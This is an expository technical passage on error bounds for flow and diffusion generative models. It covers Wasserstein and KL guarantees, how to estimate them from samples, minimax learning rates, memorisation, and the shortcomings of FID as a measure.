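Flow samplers add no noise, so two runs need only the same starting point. Let time run from 0 (noise) to 1 (data), and let $v_t$ be the true velocity field and $\hat v_t$ the learned one, with Lipschitz constant $L_t$. If the ideal run is at x and the sampler at y, the gap between them grows at a rate of at most

$$\|v_t(x)-\hat v_t(y)\|\le\|v_t(x)-\hat v_t(x)\|+L_t\,\|x-y\| .$$

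The last term works like compound interest. A small error at time s can grow by at most a factor of $\exp(\int_s^1 L_t\,dt)$ by the end. Adding up all the errors and averaging over starting points gives

$$W_2(P,Q)\le\varepsilon_v\,\exp\Big(\int_0^1 L_t\,dt\Big),$$

where $\varepsilon_v$ is the root mean squared velocity error. Benton, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2023), in *Error Bounds for Flow Matching Methods*, prove this theorem. The error is an average over the ideal run, just as in training, and the Lipschitz condition again applies to the learned field. The theorem assumes that the sampler follows the learned field exactly, so the error from finite steps comes on top.

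The exponential multiplies the velocity error by 2.7 if the integral is 1, and by 22,000 if it is 10. For the true field, $L_t$ rises steeply as the noise disappears. Benton and colleagues bound its integral using a constant λ. They assume that, given a noisy item, the variance of the noise it contains is at most λ times the original noise variance in every direction. Log-concave data have λ = 1, and a mixture of Gaussians of width σ with centres within distance R of the origin has λ = 1 + R²/σ². If the sampler lowers the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of 100, the bound multiplies the velocity error by 100^λ, which is 100 for log-concave data and 10¹⁰ for a mixture with R = 2σ.

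Even the factor of 100 is too pessimistic, since ideal runs on log-concave data never move apart. $L_t$ measures the size of the field's slope but not its sign, so it can be just as large when the field pulls points together as when it pushes them apart. Stéphanovitch instead uses a one-sided constant, which is negative when points move closer.

With early stopping, leaving less noise reduces the blur but increases the factor multiplying the velocity error. For general flow models at fixed dimension, the best trade-off gives a W2 bound of order $\varepsilon_v^{1/(2\lambda+1)}$. Halving this bound requires reducing the network's velocity error eightfold if λ = 1 and about 2,000-fold if λ = 5.

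### KL for flow samplers

A small velocity error does not guarantee a small KL. In *Flow Matching for Scalable Simulation-Based Inference*, Dax, Buchholz and colleagues (2023) use flow models to infer which parameter values could explain a scientific observation. A model that misses part of the distribution would rule out valid parameter values, so they asked whether training the velocity also controls forward KL.

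In the paper's counterexample, the data and the starting distribution are both uniform between −1 and 1, and the true velocity is zero. The learned velocity equals c for points between 0 and c, and zero elsewhere. By time 1, every point that started between 0 and c has moved to c. The model then gives probability zero to values between 0 and c, so forward KL is infinite. Yet for c = 0.01, the mean squared velocity error, c³/2, is 0.0000005, and W2 is about 0.0004.

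This field jumps at c, but even a Lipschitz condition doesn't guarantee that KL is at most a constant times the squared velocity error. Suppose the learned velocity rises linearly from 0 at the origin to 2c at the point c, then falls linearly to 0 at 2c, so its slope never exceeds 2 in size. The squared velocity error is 4c³/3, while forward KL is at least 0.86c. KL is at least 6,500 times the squared error for c = 0.01 and at least 650,000 times for c = 0.001, so no single constant works for all c. The W2 theorem still applies to this field, and at c = 0.01 it bounds W2 by 0.0085.

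To see what goes wrong, let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the densities of the ideal run and the sampler at time t. Their KL divergence changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t\|q_t)=\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[(v_t-\hat v_t)\cdot(\nabla\log p_t-\nabla\log q_t)\big].$$

The rate at which KL grows depends on the velocity error and the difference between the scores, and the score difference can be large even when the velocity error is tiny. In a diffusion sampler with noise of unit variance per unit of time, the noise subtracts half the mean squared score difference from this rate. If a is the drift error and b is the score difference, ab − b²/2 is never more than a²/2, so the rate is at most half the mean squared drift error, which is the bound from Girsanov's theorem in the last section. A flow sampler has no noise, so its rate lacks the subtracted term.

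Dax and colleagues restore a bound by assuming that the first and second derivatives of both velocity fields are bounded. The starting distribution must also have a finite second moment and a score that grows at most linearly, as a Gaussian does. The score difference then stays bounded, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)\le C\,\varepsilon_v$$

whenever $\varepsilon_v$ is below 1, with a constant that depends on the dimension and on the bounds for the derivatives. For diffusion samplers, KL shrinks with the square of the error, so this is a weaker guarantee. Nothing in training enforces the bounds on the derivatives, either. In practice, their flow models covered the whole distribution on all ten tasks of an established benchmark.

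Other KL results for flow models control the score difference in other ways. Mirafzali and Marinescu report results for flow samplers that require the learned field to have accurate derivatives as well as accurate values. Gentiloni Silveri, Durmus and Conforti add noise in *Diffusion Flow Matching* so that the path argument applies again.

If the model has learned a score, adding noise requires no retraining. Beyler and Bach describe a family of samplers between the flow and the diffusion version, with the step

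$$x\leftarrow x+\tfrac{1+a}{2}\,h\,\hat g_t(x)+\sqrt{a h}\;\xi .$$

With exact scores and infinitely small steps, all of them pass through the same distributions. Setting a = 0 gives the flow sampler and a = 1 the diffusion sampler. By the path argument, the score error adds

$$\frac{(1+a)^2}{8a}\int_\delta^T\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_t(X_t)-\nabla\log p_t(X_t)\|^2\,dt$$

to the KL bound. The factor in front is smallest at a = 1, where it is 0.5. It rises to 1.5 at a = 0.1 and 13 at a = 0.01, and becomes infinite when the noise is gone. A sampler with a tenth of the usual noise variance thus keeps a KL guarantee, with a score term three times as large.

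## Estimating either error from samples

The theorems in the last two sections bound the error using assumptions about the data and the network. Someone with a trained model would rather measure its error, but has only samples from P and often only samples from Q. Held-out data can show precisely which of two models has the lower forward KL, but not how large either KL is. In high dimensions, the obvious estimate of Wasserstein distance is mostly sampling error.

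### Comparing two models by log loss

The unknown entropy of the data cancels when we subtract one model's log loss from another's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q_1)-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q_2)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[\log q_2(X)-\log q_1(X)\big].$$

The average of the bracketed expression over m held-out items estimates the right-hand side. Its standard error is s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the bracketed expression across items.

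Suppose the second model's log density is 5 nats higher on average over n = 10,000 held-out images, and the per-image differences have standard deviation s = 40 nats. The standard error is s/√n = 0.4 nats, so the 95% interval runs from about 4.2 to 5.8 nats. The number of pixels does not enter this formula directly. Testing each model on a different set of 10,000 images would be far less precise, because every model assigns lower log densities to busy pictures than to plain ones. If each model's log loss has a standard deviation of 600 nats across images, the standard error rises to 8.5 nats, which is larger than the difference being measured.

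A test set can miss rare items with an enormous loss. If the second model's log density is a million nats too low on one image in 100,000, those images add 10 nats to its expected loss and reverse the ranking. A test set of 10,000 contains none of them 90% of the time, and the standard error then doesn't reflect them either.

### The size of the KL

To turn a log loss into a KL, we would have to know the entropy of the data. Without it, we can still get a lower bound by comparing models. If another model's log loss is 50 nats lower than ours, our KL is at least 50 nats, because the other model's KL can't be negative. An upper bound is harder to get, because the data may contain structure that no model has found. For example, a secure pseudorandom generator can expand a random 256-bit key into a string of a million bits. Such strings have an entropy of at most 256 bits, but no feasible program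 can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. A model that treats all million-bit strings as equally likely has a KL of at least 999,744 bits, but nobody could detect this from the data.

Models without a computable density are even harder to evaluate. For a diffusion sampler, the bound by Song and colleagues gives an upper limit on the log loss, but the difference between two models' bounds need not equal the difference between their KLs. For a flow sampler with infinitely small steps, the change-of-variables formula that Yang sets out for flow models gives the exact density. A diffusion sampler with the same imperfect score generally has a different output distribution, so the flow's density can't be assumed to apply to it.

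If a model gives only samples, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality still provides a lower bound,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)\ge\mathbb{E}_P\,g-\log\mathbb{E}_Q\,e^{g},$$

for any function g, such as one that a network has learned in order to separate the two sets of samples. But there is a ceiling on what samples can prove. Let Q′ be a model that draws from P with probability 0.05/n and from Q otherwise. Its density is at least 0.05/n times that of P, so KL(P‖Q′) is at most log(20n), or about 17 nats for n = 1,000,000. Yet at least 95% of the time, a set of n samples from Q′ contains none from P and looks exactly like samples from Q. No method that works from a million model samples can therefore reliably certify a KL above 17 nats, even when the true value is infinite.

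### Two samples of the same distribution look far apart

The natural way to estimate Wasserstein distance is to pair a set of data items with an equally large set of model outputs so that the average distance between paired items is as small as possible, and to use that average as the estimate. This doesn't require densities, but the estimate is far from zero even for a perfect model.

If the data have 3,072 independent standard Gaussian coordinates, two independent items lie about 78 apart, and the nearest of 10,000 items is typically about 75 away. The estimated W1 between 10,000 data items and 10,000 samples from a perfect model is therefore between 75 and 78, although the true distance is zero. A model that always outputs the zero vector gets a lower estimate, about 55, because a typical item lies about √3072 from zero.

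Let $\hat P_n$ be the distribution that picks one of n data items at random. If the data have a density and lie in a bounded region of dimension d > 2, the average W1 between $\hat P_n$ and P is of order $n^{-1/d}$. Halving this distance takes $2^d$ times as much data, or about 1,000 times as much for d = 10. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, trace the general rule to Dudley's work in the 1960s.

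The lower bound follows from a volume argument. If we place a ball around each of the n points, with a radius smaller than a constant times $n^{-1/d}$, the balls leave at least half of the probability uncovered, and that probability has to travel farther than the radius. This holds for every distribution on n points, so choosing the points carefully doesn't improve the rate.

To prove the upper bound, Weed and Bach divide space into cells and repeatedly subdivide them. At each level, they move just enough probability between neighbouring cells to correct the random surplus or shortage of items. The total stays limited because coarse cells have small relative errors and moves between fine cells are short. In more than two dimensions, the finest level contributes most to the bound. It has about as many cells as items, and each cell is about $n^{-1/d}$ wide.

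Repeating the measurement does not expose the problem, because the estimates can agree closely with each other and all be far too high. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Generative Models* (Mbacke, Clerc and Germain, 2023) uses the fact that replacing one item changes the W1 between two samples of size n by at most Δ/n, where Δ is the diameter of the space. The standard deviation of the estimate is therefore at most Δ/√(2n), which is 0.4 for images with 3,072 values between 0 and 1 and n = 10,000.

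Such an estimate is still useful as an upper limit. On average, the distance between two samples is at least the distance between the distributions they come from. For a fixed model and fresh data, the true W1 is therefore, with 95% confidence, at most the measured value plus Δ√(log 20/n), or plus 0.96 in the image example. Mbacke and colleagues prove related bounds that remain valid when the training data also serve for the measurement. The added term is then

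$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda\Delta^2}{4n},$$

where δ is the allowed probability of failure, ρ is a distribution over trained generators, π is one fixed before training, and λ is any positive number chosen in advance.

Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality gives a lower bound on W1. To estimate one, we choose a function f with slope at most 1 using part of the data, then take the difference between its averages over fresh data and fresh outputs. The error of this estimate shrinks like 1/√n. Wasserstein GANs, which are generative adversarial networks trained to reduce W1, use a network as f. Mbacke and colleagues report that Arora and others showed that W1 between samples need not approach its true value with any polynomial number of samples, whereas the largest difference in averages over a limited class of networks does approach its true value. This largest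 difference is easier to estimate because it leaves out every difference those networks can't express.

### Intrinsic dimension and clusters

The exponent improves if the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface. Weed and Bach count how many balls of diameter ε are needed to cover almost all of the probability. If this number grows like $\varepsilon^{-k}$, the sampling error shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/k}$, whatever the dimension of the surrounding space. For data with a density on a smooth, bounded surface of dimension k, no better exponent is possible.

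The faster rate can also hold when the surface has some thickness. If all distances are at most 1 and the data lie within 0.01 of a suitable 10-dimensional set, it holds until n reaches about 10¹⁵, which is beyond any realistic sample size. For data in m tight clusters of radius r, the average W1 is at most 12√(m/n) as long as n is below m/(4r²). With 10 clusters of radius 0.001 and a million items, the bound is 0.038 in any dimension. As n grows further, the slow rate eventually returns because the position within a cluster starts to matter.

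These results explain why Wasserstein estimates sometimes work better than the number of coordinates suggests, but the estimates still converge slowly for photographs. With the intrinsic dimension of about 50 reported for ImageNet, a million images give $n^{-1/50}$ = 0.76, and halving that value would take 10¹⁵ times as many images. *Minimax Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance* (2018) extends the upper bounds to unbounded spaces and notes that these bounds also limit the error of an estimate that plugs in samples.

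### Sliced and entropy-regularised distances

Sliced Wasserstein distance is a popular substitute for W1 that has a smaller sampling error because it measures a different quantity. It projects both distributions onto a line, computes W1 there, and usually averages over many random directions. On a line, matching the sorted values minimizes the total distance between paired samples, and the sampling error is of order 1/√n for data with light tails.

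Slicing makes the distance less sensitive. If a model shifts one of 3,072 coordinates by 1, W1 is 1, but the projection onto a random direction shifts by only about 0.014 on average. In one dimension, two samples of 10,000 items from the same standard Gaussian differ by about 0.018 in W1, so the shift is hard to detect. A small sliced distance therefore doesn't justify the conclusions about averages that a small W1 does.

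The entropy-regularised version adds a penalty for couplings in which one member of a pair reveals much about the other:

$$\inf\ \mathbb{E}\,\|X-Y\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{coupling}\,\big\|\,P\times Q\big),$$

where P × Q pairs items independently. Niles-Weed and Berthet (2019), in *Minimax estimation of smooth densities in Wasserstein distance*, note that earlier work established faster convergence for it. But it is not zero when P and Q agree. For two identical standard Gaussians in one dimension and λ = 1, it is 0.91. A common remedy is to subtract half of each distribution's regularised cost to itself. With a very large λ, the optimal coupling is close to independent and the corrected quantity compares little more than the means. With a very small λ, it approaches W2² and the original sampling problem comes back. A reported value is hard to interpret without λ and the scale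 of the data.

### The best possible learning rates

A generative model can have a lower error than the sampling error of $\hat P_n$ because it can smooth over the gaps between training items. How much this helps depends on the smoothness b of the density, which is roughly the number of bounded derivatives. A minimax rate is the lowest average error that any learning method can guarantee for every density of that smoothness. The table shows the rates, before constants, for b = 1, d = 10 and a million training items.

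| Error | Rate | Value | Extra data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1, best method | $n^{-(b+1)/(2b+d)}$ | 0.10 | 64 times |
| W1, copy of the training set | $n^{-1/d}$ | 0.25 | 1,024 times |
| Total variation, best method | $n^{-b/(2b+d)}$ | 0.32 | 4,096 times |
| Forward KL, best method | $n^{-2b/(2b+d)}$ | 0.10 nats | 64 times |

A simple estimator that averages the data over cells of width $h$ shows where the exponents come from. Averaging blurs real variation in the density, causing an error of order $h^b$. Each cell contains about $nh^d$ items, so random fluctuations add a relative error of $1/\sqrt{nh^d}$. The two errors are equal at $h=n^{-1/(2b+d)}$, which is 0.32 in the example. Total variation is then of order $h^b$. W1 is smaller by a factor of $h$ because the misplaced probability only has to move about one cell. Forward KL is quadratic in small relative errors, so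 it is of order $h^{2b}$.

Niles-Weed and Berthet prove that the W1 rate also holds for W2 in three or more dimensions, provided the density stays above a positive constant throughout its region. Without this condition the W2 rate is strictly worse, and no amount of smoothness brings it below $n^{-1/4}$. For example, if the data form two separate clusters one unit apart, a million items typically let us estimate each cluster's share to within 0.0005. An error of that size in the shares causes a W1 error of 0.0005 but a W2 error of √0.0005, about 0.022. Gaps in the data cause the same difficulty here as they did for the transport inequalities.

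The target can also be the blurred distribution $P_\delta$, as in most KL theorems for diffusion samplers. For data in a bounded region and a fixed dimension, Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*, find that the best KL error is of order

$$\frac{1}{n\,\delta^{d/2}} .$$

This falls like 1/n without any smoothness assumption, but the other factor can be very large. With d = 10 and a million items, the expression is 0.1 at δ = 0.1, where the blur √(dδ) is already 1, and 10,000 at δ = 0.01. If the data lie on a k-dimensional linear subspace, k replaces d. Luo and colleagues also let the data distribution move by ε in W2 after training, which adds a term of order ε²/δ to the KL. No method can avoid this term, and collecting more data from before the move does not reduce it.

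### Which models attain them

Several kinds of model reach the W1 rate up to small factors. *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* (Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki, 2023) first proved this for diffusion models, in both W1 and total variation. The proof assumes that the density is supported on a cube, stays above a positive constant there and is especially smooth near the boundary. The W1 result uses a modified training procedure.

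Stéphanovitch, Aamari and Levrard (2025), in *Generalization bounds for score-based generative models*, give a shorter proof of the W1 rate that covers diffusion and flow samplers, any positive b, and some data with unbounded range. They also found a mistake they could repair in a lemma by Oko and colleagues, and another in an earlier flow matching proof that seems to affect the whole argument. Kunkel and Trabs (2025), in *On the minimax optimality of Flow Matching*, avoid the second problem and obtain the optimal Wasserstein rate up to logarithmic factors. They do this by relating flow matching to kernel density estimation, which replaces each training item with a small smooth bump.

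*Wasserstein GANs are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* (2023) proves that adversarial training can be minimax optimal too. For the original GAN objective, *Rates of convergence for density estimation with generative adversarial networks* (Belomestny, Moulines and colleagues, 2021) proves a rate of $(\log n/n)^{2b/(2b+d)}$ in Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence averages the KLs from P and from Q to their equal mixture, so it stays finite even when P and Q do not overlap.

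Optimal KL results are rarer. Miyatake (2026), in *Approximation Families and the Statistical Efficiency of Denoising Score Matching*, attains the optimal rate for smooth densities on a torus, a space that wraps around at its edges. The method approximates the score by waves up to frequency $N$. Leaving out higher frequencies adds an error of order $N^{-2b}$, and estimating about $N^d$ coefficients adds one of order $N^d/n$. Choosing $N$ to balance the two errors gives the KL rate. The choice of functions matters a great deal. With polynomials instead of waves, and a different noising process on the line, the asymptotic variance of ordinary score matching grows about fourfold with each extra degree, along a subsequence of degrees, even for data very close to a Gaussian. For discrete data, *Minimax Optimality of Score-Entropy Discrete Diffusion* (2026) shows that a nearly optimal number of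 training items suffices for a KL guarantee, given accurate initialisation and sufficiently fine steps.

These results don't show that an ordinary training run reaches these rates. *Optimal score function estimation via derivatives constraints* (2026) observes that the proofs usually rely on kernel estimators or specially built networks quite unlike those used in practice. Stéphanovitch and colleagues assume that training finds the minimum of the loss or comes close enough to it.

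The constants in these bounds can also be very large. For data on a k-dimensional surface, *Intrinsic Wasserstein Rates for Score-Based Generative Models on Smooth Manifolds* attains the W1 exponent with k in place of the full dimension d, but its bound also contains d raised to a power of order k. If that power were 10, the factor for images with 3,072 pixel values would be about 10³⁵. The same paper lists a result by Azangulov and colleagues that contains only the square root of d, but it applies to a more elaborate method that first fits local models of the surface.

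*Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* assumes no smoothness and requires only finite moments. Its W1 rate is roughly $n^{-1/k}$ for data on a regular k-dimensional surface. A copy of the training set achieves the same rate, so the theorem can't explain why a diffusion model would do better than memorising.

### What each measure says about memorisation

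A model that memorizes its training set and outputs items from it at random still converges to P in W1 as the number of training items n grows. If P has a density, the model's forward KL is infinite and its total variation distance from P is 1 for every n, because a finite set of items has probability zero under P.

Unlimited training pushes diffusion models towards memorising the training set. By Tweedie's identity, the best possible denoiser for a finite training set is a weighted average of training items, and a sampler that follows it exactly ends at one of them. Oko and colleagues note that De Bortoli's bound on the number of training items assumes a network that fits the corresponding score almost perfectly. The resulting rate of $n^{-1/d}$ therefore applies to a memorising model, and no smoothness assumption can improve it much. Yang surveys models that come close to P before they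 start to memorise. If training stops early, their error in W2 or KL falls like $n^{-\alpha}$, where α does not depend on d. The minimax bounds show that smoothness alone can't give such a rate, so these results need targets with more structure.

In the table of rates, a model that memorises its training set has a W1 of 0.25 instead of 0.10. That difference is hard to measure because the training items are themselves samples from P, so comparing them with a test set looks just like comparing fresh data with a test set. If the comparison uses the training set as its reference, the memorising model scores zero, which is better than the true distribution's score.

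Held-out log loss detects a model that only copies its training data. Suppose the model adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 to each memorised item, which gives it a density. In the Gaussian example above, the nearest of 10,000 training items is 75 away from a held-out item, so the squared-distance term in that item's log loss is 75²/(2 × 0.01²), or about 28 million nats. But a model that copies only most of the time can go undetected, as with the 99% noise example.

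| Model | W1 from P | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Always copies a training item | of order $n^{-1/d}$ | infinite if the data have a density |
| Copies 99% of the time, otherwise uses a good model | at most 0.99 times the copy's W1 plus 0.01 times the good model's | at most 4.61 nats above the good model's |

A small forward KL therefore rules out a model that can only copy, but not one that usually copies. More direct tests compare the outputs with the training set. A model that copies at random from 50,000 items should also produce about 10 repeated pairs in 1,000 outputs. If the model has a density, copying can also show up as a far lower log loss on training items than on held-out ones. A model that usually copies has this gap even though its held-out loss looks good.

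### Fréchet Inception Distance

Developers of image models often avoid the sampling problem by comparing images through a few statistics. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) passes real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and records 2,048 internal values, called features, for each image. With means $\mu_P,\mu_Q$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_P,\Sigma_Q$ of these features,

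$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\Big(\Sigma_P+\Sigma_Q-2\big(\Sigma_P^{1/2}\,\Sigma_Q\,\Sigma_P^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big),$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is the squared W2 distance between two Gaussians with these means and covariances. For a single feature it is simply the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

FID is never larger than the squared W2 between the actual feature distributions, but it can be much smaller. If a feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the model gives it a standard Gaussian distribution, FID is zero while W2 is 0.64 and total variation is 1. A zero FID means only that the means and covariances of the features agree.

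Since FID depends only on means and covariances, its sampling error shrinks much faster than that of W1, but even a perfect model scores above zero on finite samples. With 100 independent Gaussian features of unit variance, two samples of 1,000 images from the same distribution have an FID of about 5. With 10,000 images each, it is about 0.5. By comparison, shifting every feature of one distribution by 0.1 adds only 1. FID values are comparable only when they come from the same number of images, the same reference set and the same features.

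*Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models* tests diffusion models trained on 1,000 to 10,000 images, which an existing generator made to vary in only 10 or 100 underlying coordinates. FID was much lower for 10 coordinates at every training size, which fits the theory that intrinsic dimension governs learning. But each FID was computed from only 256 generated images, so the rank of their covariance matrix was at most 255. More varied images also tend to produce a larger sampling error, so part of the gap could exist even between perfect models. Averaging over ten repetitions reduced the random error but not the bias from using so few images.

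FID and log loss can also rank models in opposite orders, because they are sensitive to different faults. For example, suppose two models generate images with 3,072 values between 0 and 1. The first is perfect except that one kind of object appears in only 0.1% of its images, compared with 10% of the data. The second model's only fault is that the fine grain in each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.002 instead of 0.001.

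| Fault | Forward KL | Bits per dimension | Effect on FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of object nearly missing | 0.37 nats | 0.0002 | at least 0.98 if its average features lie 10 units from the rest |
| Grain twice as strong | up to 977 nats | up to 0.46 | at most 0.003·L² if the features have Lipschitz constant L |

The second KL is at the upper end of its range when the clean pictures differ enough for the grain to stand out. Log loss then gives a much better score to the model with the missing objects, whereas FID gives a better score to the one with invisible extra grain, unless FID's features are very sensitive to that grain. Log loss is the right criterion for compressing the images, but not for generating a varied set.

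Song and colleagues found the same conflict in trained models. The weighting from their KL bound improved log loss but not FID. That weighting emphasizes low noise levels more, where only fine detail is left to determine.

Neither log loss nor FID can replace human judgement of how images look. Grain that no viewer would notice can change log loss by hundreds of nats. FID can be zero for two sets of images that look obviously different, if their features have the same means and covariances.
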